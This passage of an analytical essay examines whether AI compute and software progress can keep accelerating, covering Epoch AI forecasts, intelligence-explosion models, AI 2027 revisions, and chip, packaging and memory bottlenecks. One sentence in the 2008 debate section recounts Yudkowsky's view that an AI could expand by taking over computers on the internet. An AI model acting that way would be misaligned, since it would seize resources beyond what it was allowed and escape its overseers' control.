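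He also has a financial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reports that he now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's principles, with large bets on power generation.

### Longer projects and slower growth

Epoch AI itself gives a strong argument against uninterrupted growth. Investors cannot tell whether a thousandfold expansion would pay off, so they are likely to fund smaller steps and check the results of each before paying for the next. In a later essay, Epoch AI argues that larger steps take longer. A developer can rent chips for less than $30 million almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. An investment of $10–30 billion may require a very large site or a new power plant, with a lead time of two to three years. An investment of $300 billion requires new chip plants,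 which take four to five years.

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and that its annual compute spending had grown 2.2-fold in a year. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase lengthens lead times by about a year, which would push that date back to around 2035.

A simplified calculation shows how the delay accumulates. Suppose a developer takes one year to multiply its compute by 2.2 and waits for the results before starting again. Once it has ten times as much compute, the same increase takes two years, so annual growth falls to about 1.5-fold. If lead times lengthen smoothly in between, going from $15 billion to $150 billion takes 4.4 years instead of 2.9. Going from there to $1 trillion takes another 5.8 years instead of 2.4, for a total of about ten years rather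 than five.

The result is sensitive to the number of months assumed per tenfold increase, which is uncertain. Epoch AI also mentions eight months and allows that it could be four, in which case the same calculation gives seven years. Developers could also shorten the projects. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have all the money. Better forecasts of what AI will earn would let investors commit without waiting for each product.

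So far, spending has accelerated. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast puts its data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow sixfold in two years, which suggests that OpenAI is committing to several increases in scale at once instead of waiting for the results of each.

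But much of the spending in 2026 pays for projects that companies began earlier, so longer lead times could still cause a slowdown later. Even OpenAI's forecast implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold between 2023 and 2025. Overlapping the steps also exposes investors to larger losses if demand is lower than expected. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that five large cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

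### The 2024 assumptions in late 2026

Two years of data allow a partial check of the forecasts. Most of the recent figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated on 5 November.

| Assumption in 2024 | Published figures by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The computing power of new AI chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Held |
| Data-centre campuses of 1–5 GW are possible by 2030 | Largest sites at about 1 GW | Lower end reached |
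| The largest cluster in 2026 has 1 million H100 equivalents | 1.5 million at the largest site | Exceeded |
| Training runs become three times as long by 2030 | About two months in 2025 | Not holding |
| The largest training run grows about fourfold a year | No known estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 | Unknown |

The first range combines Epoch AI's forecast that the number of chips will grow by 30–100% a year with its assumption that new chips will improve by 44% a year. Actual growth is in the upper half of the range, although it has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The Decoder (2026) reported in January that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents. That stock needs to grow only 1.6-fold a year to reach 100 million by January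 2030.

Growth in raw computing power also understates some of the gains. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The rates differ because running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips.

Aschenbrenner's projections for 2026 have proved accurate. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has one and a half times the computing power he projected. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle also fits his estimates, at about 1 GW and a cost of about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. His projection for 2028 looks harder to meet at a single site. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, well short of the ten million he projected, though a developer could combine several sites.

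Training runs are the hardest part to check. As of July 2026, the largest run with a published estimate was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5e26 FLOP. That was above the trend from 2024, which implied about 2e26 FLOP when Grok 4 came out in July 2025. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times as large, and fourfold annual growth from there would reach that size in late 2029.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the models of 2026 kept to that path. The AI publication Transformer reported that scepticism about larger pretraining runs (the initial training on huge amounts of text) grew after GPT-4.5 disappointed in February 2025. Other developers may since have chosen smaller final runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. If so, a pause in the growth of the largest run would reflect what developers find worthwhile rather than a shortage of chips or power.

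## The view that better software can outrun hardware

A shortage of new chips would not rule out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research keep finding better algorithms for the chips companies already have.

### From Good's machine to present models

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good did not assume that hardware would stay the same. He expected the first such machine to need a vast amount of circuitry working in parallel, and because each machine would design the next, each round of improvement might require building new hardware.

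In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve rapidly by rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky thought it could do so on modest hardware, and could then gain more by taking over computers on the internet. Hanson replied that innovation usually comes from many firms that trade and copy small improvements, so a single project was unlikely to outgrow everyone else.

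Estimates of the speed of an intelligence explosion have varied widely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) quote Yudkowsky's 2013 view that an explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds", which he based on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. A year later, Bostrom thought a transition of days or weeks was plausible. Davidson and Houlden instead use measurements from recent machine learning and specify how much compute the AI has.

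### Hardware overhang

The AI Yudkowsky describes benefits from computers that other people have already built. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for chips already in place that a better algorithm could use at once. A chip plant takes years to build, but a company can copy a new model onto its existing machines almost immediately.

A short calculation shows how large a workforce existing chips could support. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100. Assume 10% utilisation, rather than the 40% in Meta's training run, because chips spend more time fetching parameters from memory when generating text than when training. At two operations per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 2e12 FLOP per token.

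100,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.10 = 1e19 FLOP per second

1e19 FLOP per second ÷ 2e12 FLOP per token = 5 million tokens per second

5 million tokens per second ÷ 50 tokens per second for each copy = 100,000 copies

Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times as fast as people speak. Copies can share chips. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills the memory of at least 25 H100s, and each such group would work on about 25 streams of text at once. At that rate of about one copy per H100, the largest site in 2026, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could run 1.5 million copies. Neither workforce would need a new data centre.

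The arithmetic doesn't show whether the model is good enough for each copy to do a researcher's job. The chips are also already in use, so a company that wanted 100,000 AI researchers would have to take chips away from experiments or customers. It could do so as soon as it thought the research was worth more than those uses.

### How the feedback loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the modern version of the loop in a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation. AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Those researchers then make further discoveries. But discoveries get harder to make, so the loop may speed up or slow down.

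Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose 100 AI researchers take over a field in which people have already done 1,000 researcher-months of work. They need ten months to double that total. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice in that time, and the same chips can then run 400 researchers. The next doubling of research effort takes another 2,000 researcher-months, which they complete in five months. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, and the resulting 141 researchers need fourteen months for the next doubling.

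| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of effort | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Second doubling | 14 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| Third doubling | 20 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| Fourth doubling | 28 months | 10 months | 1.25 months |
| Researchers afterwards | 400 | 1,600 | 25,600 |

For simplicity, the workforce in this example grows only at the end of each round. Efficiency keeps rising in all three columns, but when r is below 1, the rounds get longer and progress slows. When r is above 1, the rounds get shorter. At r = 2, infinitely many rounds would fit into 20 months, which is impossible, so a realistic model also needs a ceiling on how efficient software can become.

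Leaving out compute, the general equation is:

growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. The table uses λ = 1.

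### Estimates of r

All the evidence on r comes from human research. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times with each doubling of research effort. They then adjust this figure for the ways a feedback loop of AI-run research would differ.

| Reason for the adjustment | Resulting estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
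| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware offer easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They estimate that r is plausibly between 0.4 and 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1.

The central estimate is so close to 1 that a modest error in any one step could reverse the conclusion. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 relies on toy machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and the next increase is largely a judgement. Davidson and Houlden also estimated r using only savings in the cost of running a model, without gains in capability. The result was about 1 to 2, so their case for acceleration does not rest entirely on the most speculative step.

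The growth of compute is harder to correct for. Researchers had more and more chips during the years the data cover, so it is difficult to tell how much they would have achieved without the extra chips. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter for this reason, but other researchers dispute whether the loop could keep going at all if compute were scarce.

### How much progress could fit into one year

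The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not its speed when the loop starts. Davidson and Houlden simulated a developer with fixed compute that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They ran the simulation many times, drawing r and three other uncertain quantities at random from ranges they found plausible.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such a developer would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent annual gain from software and additional compute combined. They attribute half of that gain to software, so achieving three years of progress through software alone would require six years' worth of ordinary software progress.

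Software research would therefore have to go six times as fast as before to reach the three-year mark, and twenty times as fast to reach the ten-year mark. Davidson and Houlden assume that the AI workforce immediately speeds up software research by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. That distribution gives a 60% chance of at least a sixfold jump and a 17% chance of at least a twentyfold jump, nearly the same as their two main results. This suggests that the results depend heavily on the size of the initial jump, and that acceleration in some simulations roughly offsets slowdowns in others.

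The evidence for that jump is weak. One survey asked five AI researchers how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 10 times for software. A simple economic model gives 15 times. In that model, 30 times as many researchers speed up the work only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate effort and share a fixed amount of compute, while thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up a further 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easier discoveries.

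They are least certain about how much room software has left to improve. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 1e28 FLOP and that a human lifetime of learning takes about 1e24, so matching human learning would be a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude because brains learn from little data for their size, spend much of their time on irrelevant material and are constrained by biology. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, so acceleration in a typical case is brief.

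Even the favourable cases are much slower than the explosions that Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought possible. If r is 2.5, algorithmic efficiency has to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a fundamentally new approach to AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two sceptics they cite, doubt that the loop could improve algorithmic efficiency more than tenfold.

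The simulation holds compute fixed, so it understates progress if the developer keeps buying chips. It also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe, although such pauses would slow progress. When Davidson and Houlden added the time needed to train each new model, the results barely changed. When they let AI speed up research gradually beforehand, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%.

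### Models that include hardware

Two of the best-known models of rapid AI progress include hardware explicitly, contrary to what the critics' complaint suggests. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model tracks spending on chips and research into better chips and algorithms. As AI gradually takes over more of the work, both hardware and software improve faster. His median estimate was about three years between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Because some of the acceleration comes from more and better chips, shortages of memory or electricity would slow progress in this model more directly than in the simulation with fixed compute.

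In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In a supplement on compute, co-author Romeo Dean projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. That projection looks reasonable so far. The equivalent of 15 million H100s was reported in January 2026, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring that to nearly 90 million by December 2027.

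The most rapid progress in *AI 2027* comes from software. The scenario's forecasters estimated its speed mainly from judgements of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion faster than the scenario's median.

### Revisions up to November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to help researchers less before that point. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

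In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. It also began to simulate the training runs that turn better algorithms into better AI models, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts. Its forecasting model still left out AI that speeds up chip design or production, and two of the forecasters shortened their personal estimates to allow for this.

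In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

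Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR put the growth in benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it to AI, whose share it guessed was about 80%. Lifland and colleagues used that guess to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

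The METR assessment is important evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but it is only indirect evidence for an explosion on fixed hardware. Anthropic's compute was also growing rapidly, and ruling out faster growth in training compute does not show how much extra compute for experiments contributed. One measured speed-up is also not enough to determine r, which depends on whether each further gain comes faster than the last. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

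The new forecast combines several methods. Simple extrapolations of AI's research judgement, of the productivity gains that employees report and of the share of research that Anthropic has automated give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also kept only the runs of its existing model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, and the group has not established why the model was wrong. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved back.

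Other close observers of the field differ on how much to infer. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move the date considerably.

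## Can chip and memory production grow fast enough?

Most forecasts of rapid AI progress, including those that rely on better software, assume that factories will keep increasing chip production. For that to happen, manufacturers have to increase their output of lithography machines, processor wafers, packaging and memory.

### Lithography machines

A chip plant builds a processor layer by layer on a silicon wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, and adds or removes material to match the pattern. The layers with the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's machines produce this light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser, and aim it with mirrors made mainly by the German company Carl Zeiss. The parts that carry the pattern and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration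 of gravity, yet each layer must line up with the one below to within about three nanometres.

Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, he estimates that ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year and will make 80 in 2027 and only a little over 100 by 2030. Each costs $300–400 million.

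He also estimates how many machines it takes to produce one gigawatt (GW) of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation. That much computing equipment requires about 55,000 wafers made with a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 made with an older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The other wafers need fewer passes each and bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

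75 × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines working for a year. As a rough check, Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* cites a 2018 rule from ASML that one machine can expose a single layer on 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 a year. Newer machines are faster, so Patel's figure may be somewhat high.

Chip makers already own 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML's expected output would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if the machines made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

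Patel estimates current additions at 20–30 GW a year. Going from 25 GW in 2026 to 200 GW in 2030 would require growth of about 1.7-fold a year. If chips also keep doing about 28% more computing per watt each year, new compute could grow 2.2-fold annually. If AI got only half of the lithography machines' time, that rate would fall to 1.8-fold, and the compute added in 2030 would be about eleven times that added in 2026, compared with 39 times if growth were 2.5-fold a year. On these numbers, lithography slows the expansion considerably but still allows much more compute.

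The estimate assumes a gigawatt of later chips will need as many passes as a gigawatt of Rubin. It also leaves out improvements in the machines, and ASML is working on a light source twice as powerful. Buyers could pay for more machines, since three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion and a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. Patel doubts money would help much before 2030. ASML's supply chain includes over ten thousand companies, and he thinks fewer than a thousand specialists at Zeiss make the optics. Many suppliers have also lived through several slumps and don't believe the AI companies' forecasts, so they plan for less growth than their customers want.

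### Processor wafers

Patel estimates that a new plant for processor wafers takes two to three years to build, which is less than some other estimates. The machines inside also have long lead times.

AI companies have so far been able to expand without waiting for new chip plants because they use only a small part of existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the chips produced in 2025 required 3.2–3.5 million wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of those wafers. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment, whose makers AI companies can outbid.

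Patel thinks this slack has largely gone now that Nvidia is TSMC's biggest customer. AI companies' 12% share suggests that more slack remained in 2025 than he implies, but it could disappear quickly. If these companies doubled their wafer use each year while total output stayed the same, their share would reach 48% after two years and 96% after three. They also have to order well ahead. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more AI chips late in 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

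Older plants could make up some of a shortfall by producing chips that have larger transistors but use many recent design improvements. But large models run on many chips at once, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. Patel says that for some models, at 100 tokens a second, Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 20 times as much work as the previous generation, although their arithmetic is only two or three times as fast and the manufacturing process is about the same. Comparing transistors or FLOP therefore makes old plants look more useful than they are. Companies might still use them if compute became valuable enough.

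### Packaging

TSMC's packaging process, called CoWoS, mounts the processor and its memory on a thin layer of silicon, which carries far denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. This step was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but Epoch AI has collected industry estimates of how quickly it grew.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth at the midpoint |
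|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |

Packaging is simpler than making the chips themselves, which helps explain why TSMC could expand it so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four designers take 80–85% of this capacity even after the expansion. That leaves few other customers to displace, unlike with wafers, so further growth in packaging has to come mostly from new lines.

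As packaging became easier to get, memory ran short.

### Why AI memory displaces other memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked DRAM chips, the type used as working memory in phones and computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make both HBM and most ordinary DRAM, partly on the same production lines. A wafer used for HBM yields only a quarter to a third as many bits as one used for ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabyte of HBM made with capacity taken from ordinary DRAM leaves three or four fewer gigabytes for phones and computers.

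AI companies accept this because ordinary memory is too slow. Patel compares how much data each type can move through the same stretch of a chip's edge, where space is scarce. An HBM4 stack, the kind that Rubin uses, has 2,048 data connections that each carry about 10 billion bits a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.5 terabytes per second

Ordinary DDR5 memory would deliver 64–128 gigabytes per second in that space, a fortieth to a twentieth as much. An AI chip with DDR5 would have more memory but would spend much of its time waiting for data.

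Prices can also lead makers to shift production from HBM back to ordinary memory. In October 2025 the market research firm TrendForce expected ordinary server memory to become more profitable than HBM3e, the previous type of HBM, early in 2026. It predicted that makers might then move capacity back, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). AI data centres also need ordinary memory, so different parts of an AI server can compete for the same wafers.

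### The shortage of 2026

The shortage began with a slump in 2023, when memory makers lost money. By Patel's account, they built no new plants for three to four years. Meanwhile, developers released models that work through long chains of reasoning, which takes more memory because the models store intermediate results for every token they have processed. Patel says that this demand took about a year to show up in prices and that manufacturers took another three to six months to start building.

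TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reports industry revenue of $41.4 billion just before the steepest price rises. TrendForce's later figures come from reports on trade and news sites. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) covers the fourth quarter of 2025, and its *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) covers the third quarter of 2026. The table's figure for the first quarter of 2026 is derived from the second quarter's growth rate.

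| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +31% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29% |
| Q1 2026 | About $97 billion | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +60% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

Revenue rose almost 4.7-fold in a year, mostly because prices rose. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Micron's average price rose about 17% while its bit shipments fell about 4%, so its revenue grew about 12%. Samsung and SK Hynix increased their shipments by only a few per cent. TrendForce described the industry's growth in bits as modest in the second quarter of 2026 as well. Even if shipments grew by 20% over the year, the average price must have risen nearly fourfold.

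In January 2026, Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 55–60% that quarter. By late February, TrendForce had raised its forecast to 90–95%. Price increases then slowed. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) predicted a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter, because makers of phones and computers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. TrendForce expects 10–15% for the fourth quarter. These slower increases do not show that supply has caught up, because nearly half of all purchases now fall under long-term contracts that cap the price.

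Some memory that would have gone into consumer devices now goes to AI. Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500–600 million in 2027, mostly because cheap models would become unaffordable. When he spoke, phones, computers and other consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand, so AI companies could take more. But the lost sales are mainly of cheap phones, which contain less memory than expensive ones, so halving the number of phones frees much less than half of the memory used in phones.

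Chip designers can also use less memory per processor. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for its next product, Rubin Ultra. Each processor would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would serve 50% more processors. The cost per bit would be 10–20% higher. Large models would also have to be spread across more chips, so the amount of useful work would rise by less than 50%.

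The lasting solution is to build new plants, but Patel does not expect them to make much difference before late 2027 or 2028. They take about two years to build, partly because the air inside has to be almost free of particles, and manufacturers have nowhere to install more machines until the plants are built. In the meantime, Micron has bought an existing plant in Taiwan, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

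Predictions of when the shortage will end range from the end of 2027 to 2030. Epoch AI expects HBM to remain a bottleneck through 2027. VGC's *‘F***ing annoying’* (2026) reports that the wider memory shortage should worsen in 2027 and last until at least 2028. UNIAN's *Оперативная память должна быть в дата-центрах, а не в домашних ПК* gives 2030 but does not attribute the date to anyone. Micron's management declines to give a date. Construction times make an end before 2028 unlikely. TrendForce also expects the supply of standard server memory modules to grow by only 15–20% in 2027, well behind shipments of the processors that use them. The shortage would last until 2030 only if demand also outgrew the new plants' output or their owners delayed them.

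### What a budget buys

When memory prices rise this fast, spending on AI hardware can grow much faster than the amount of computing it pays for. If memory makes up a share m of the cost of some equipment, and its price rises by a factor p while everything else costs the same, then:

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − m + m × p

Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of large technology companies' capital spending in 2026. Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of AI chip components. Epoch AI finds that this share rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

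| Memory's share of cost | Memory price | New cost | Equipment a fixed budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Doubles | 1.30 times | 77% |
| 30% | Rises fourfold | 1.90 times | 53% |
| 63% | Doubles | 1.63 times | 61% |
| 63% | Rises fourfold | 2.89 times | 35% |

The lower rows show what the parts cost a chip designer, who can absorb some of the increase by accepting a lower profit margin. A fourfold rise is also probably too high for HBM, because TrendForce forecast that HBM prices would rise more slowly than ordinary memory prices in early 2026. The upper rows are therefore closer to what data-centre owners face, although all the rows assume that nobody switches to designs with less memory.

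In 2025, spending on components by the four big chip designers grew about 2.4-fold, from $22 billion to $52 billion, while newly installed AI compute grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. Better chips more than made up for higher costs. That ratio predates the higher memory prices of 2026, so applying it to 2026 spending would probably overestimate how much compute the money bought.

Chip rents have also risen. Patel says that an H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, and that some AI laboratories have since agreed to pay up to $2.40, or 20% more, for the same computing from chips that are two years older. Companies that signed five-year contracts earlier still pay the old price, so two developers with equal budgets can have different amounts of compute.

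Timing also makes spending a less accurate measure of how many chips are running in a given year. Some of Google's 2026 spending goes on deposits for turbines that will arrive in 2028 and 2029, and on data centres for 2027.

### How fast installed compute is growing

Counting the chips is better, and Epoch AI does this using company accounts and analysts' reports. Its figures cover both the compute that companies add each year and their total installed compute, which can grow at different rates.

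The total roughly tripled in 2025, to the 15 million H100 equivalents reported in January 2026, so companies must have added about 10 million that year. If the amount added keeps growing at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates, the totals come out as follows:

| Year | Added (million H100 equivalents) | Total at year end | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 15 | 3-fold |
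| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 63 | 103 | 2.6-fold |

This extrapolation ignores chips going out of service, but it fits the most recent measurement, in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, of 2.6-fold growth in a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, includes the surge that followed ChatGPT. The best current estimate is therefore that installed AI compute is growing roughly 2.5- to 2.7-fold a year.

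The memory shortage hasn't stopped that growth. Epoch AI finds that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100 equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest. One company's quarterly growth can reflect a product launch, but growth this large would have been hard to achieve if memory makers had not given AI chips priority. So far phone and computer buyers seem to have borne much of the shortage, so it has probably affected AI less than the price rises suggest.

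### Building for orders that never come

Chip makers could also build too much. Altman warned in November 2026, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, that several of them were basing their plans on the same few customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an AI company plans to buy 10 GW of chips and three suppliers each expect to win half the order. Together they will prepare to make 15 GW, and a third of that will have no buyer. Altman added that customers can only install chips as fast as they can open data centres.

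The warning deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit from a surplus, which would make its chips cheaper. But Altman accepts that supply still lags behind demand, and in early November he wrote that he had long argued for the world to make more memory. Micron has already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and AMD reports more demand than it can meet. However, contracts for 2027 are weak evidence of demand for a plant that opens in 2028, and the later plants face the greatest risk. Fakti cites estimates that AI companies Nvidia has backed could provide about a quarter of its revenue next year, so their demand depends partly on their supplier.

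Building too much would help AI developers at first, because the chips and factories would still exist and prices would fall. It would hurt them later if manufacturers stopped expanding, as memory makers did after their losses in 2023. Developers that wanted to grow quickly in the early 2030s might then have to wait two or three years for new plants. Fear of a slump also limits growth now by making suppliers cautious. Long-term contracts and customers' offers to finance production lines reduce that fear by moving part of the risk to the buyers.

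### The figures to watch

Counts of physical output would answer most of this question, and several should be available by early 2028. If about 25 million H100 equivalents were added in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, production would have kept up with its recent trend. If additions grew only 1.5-fold in 2027, to fewer than 40 million, something would have slowed them. Checking whether memory was the cause would require data on HBM bits shipped, not revenue, and on the amount of memory in each AI chip. Packaging would be a more likely cause if CoWoS capacity had stopped growing while memory makers had stock to sell.

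The most useful number for processor wafers is AI's share of 3-nanometre output. If that share were still well below half at the end of 2027, AI companies would have some room to outbid others. After 2027, the most important numbers are how many EUV machines ASML ships and how many wafers each can expose in an hour. Patel expects 80 machines in 2027. If ASML ships many more, or the new ones work much faster, his ceiling of 200 GW a year for 2030 is too low.

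## Can data centres get electricity in time?

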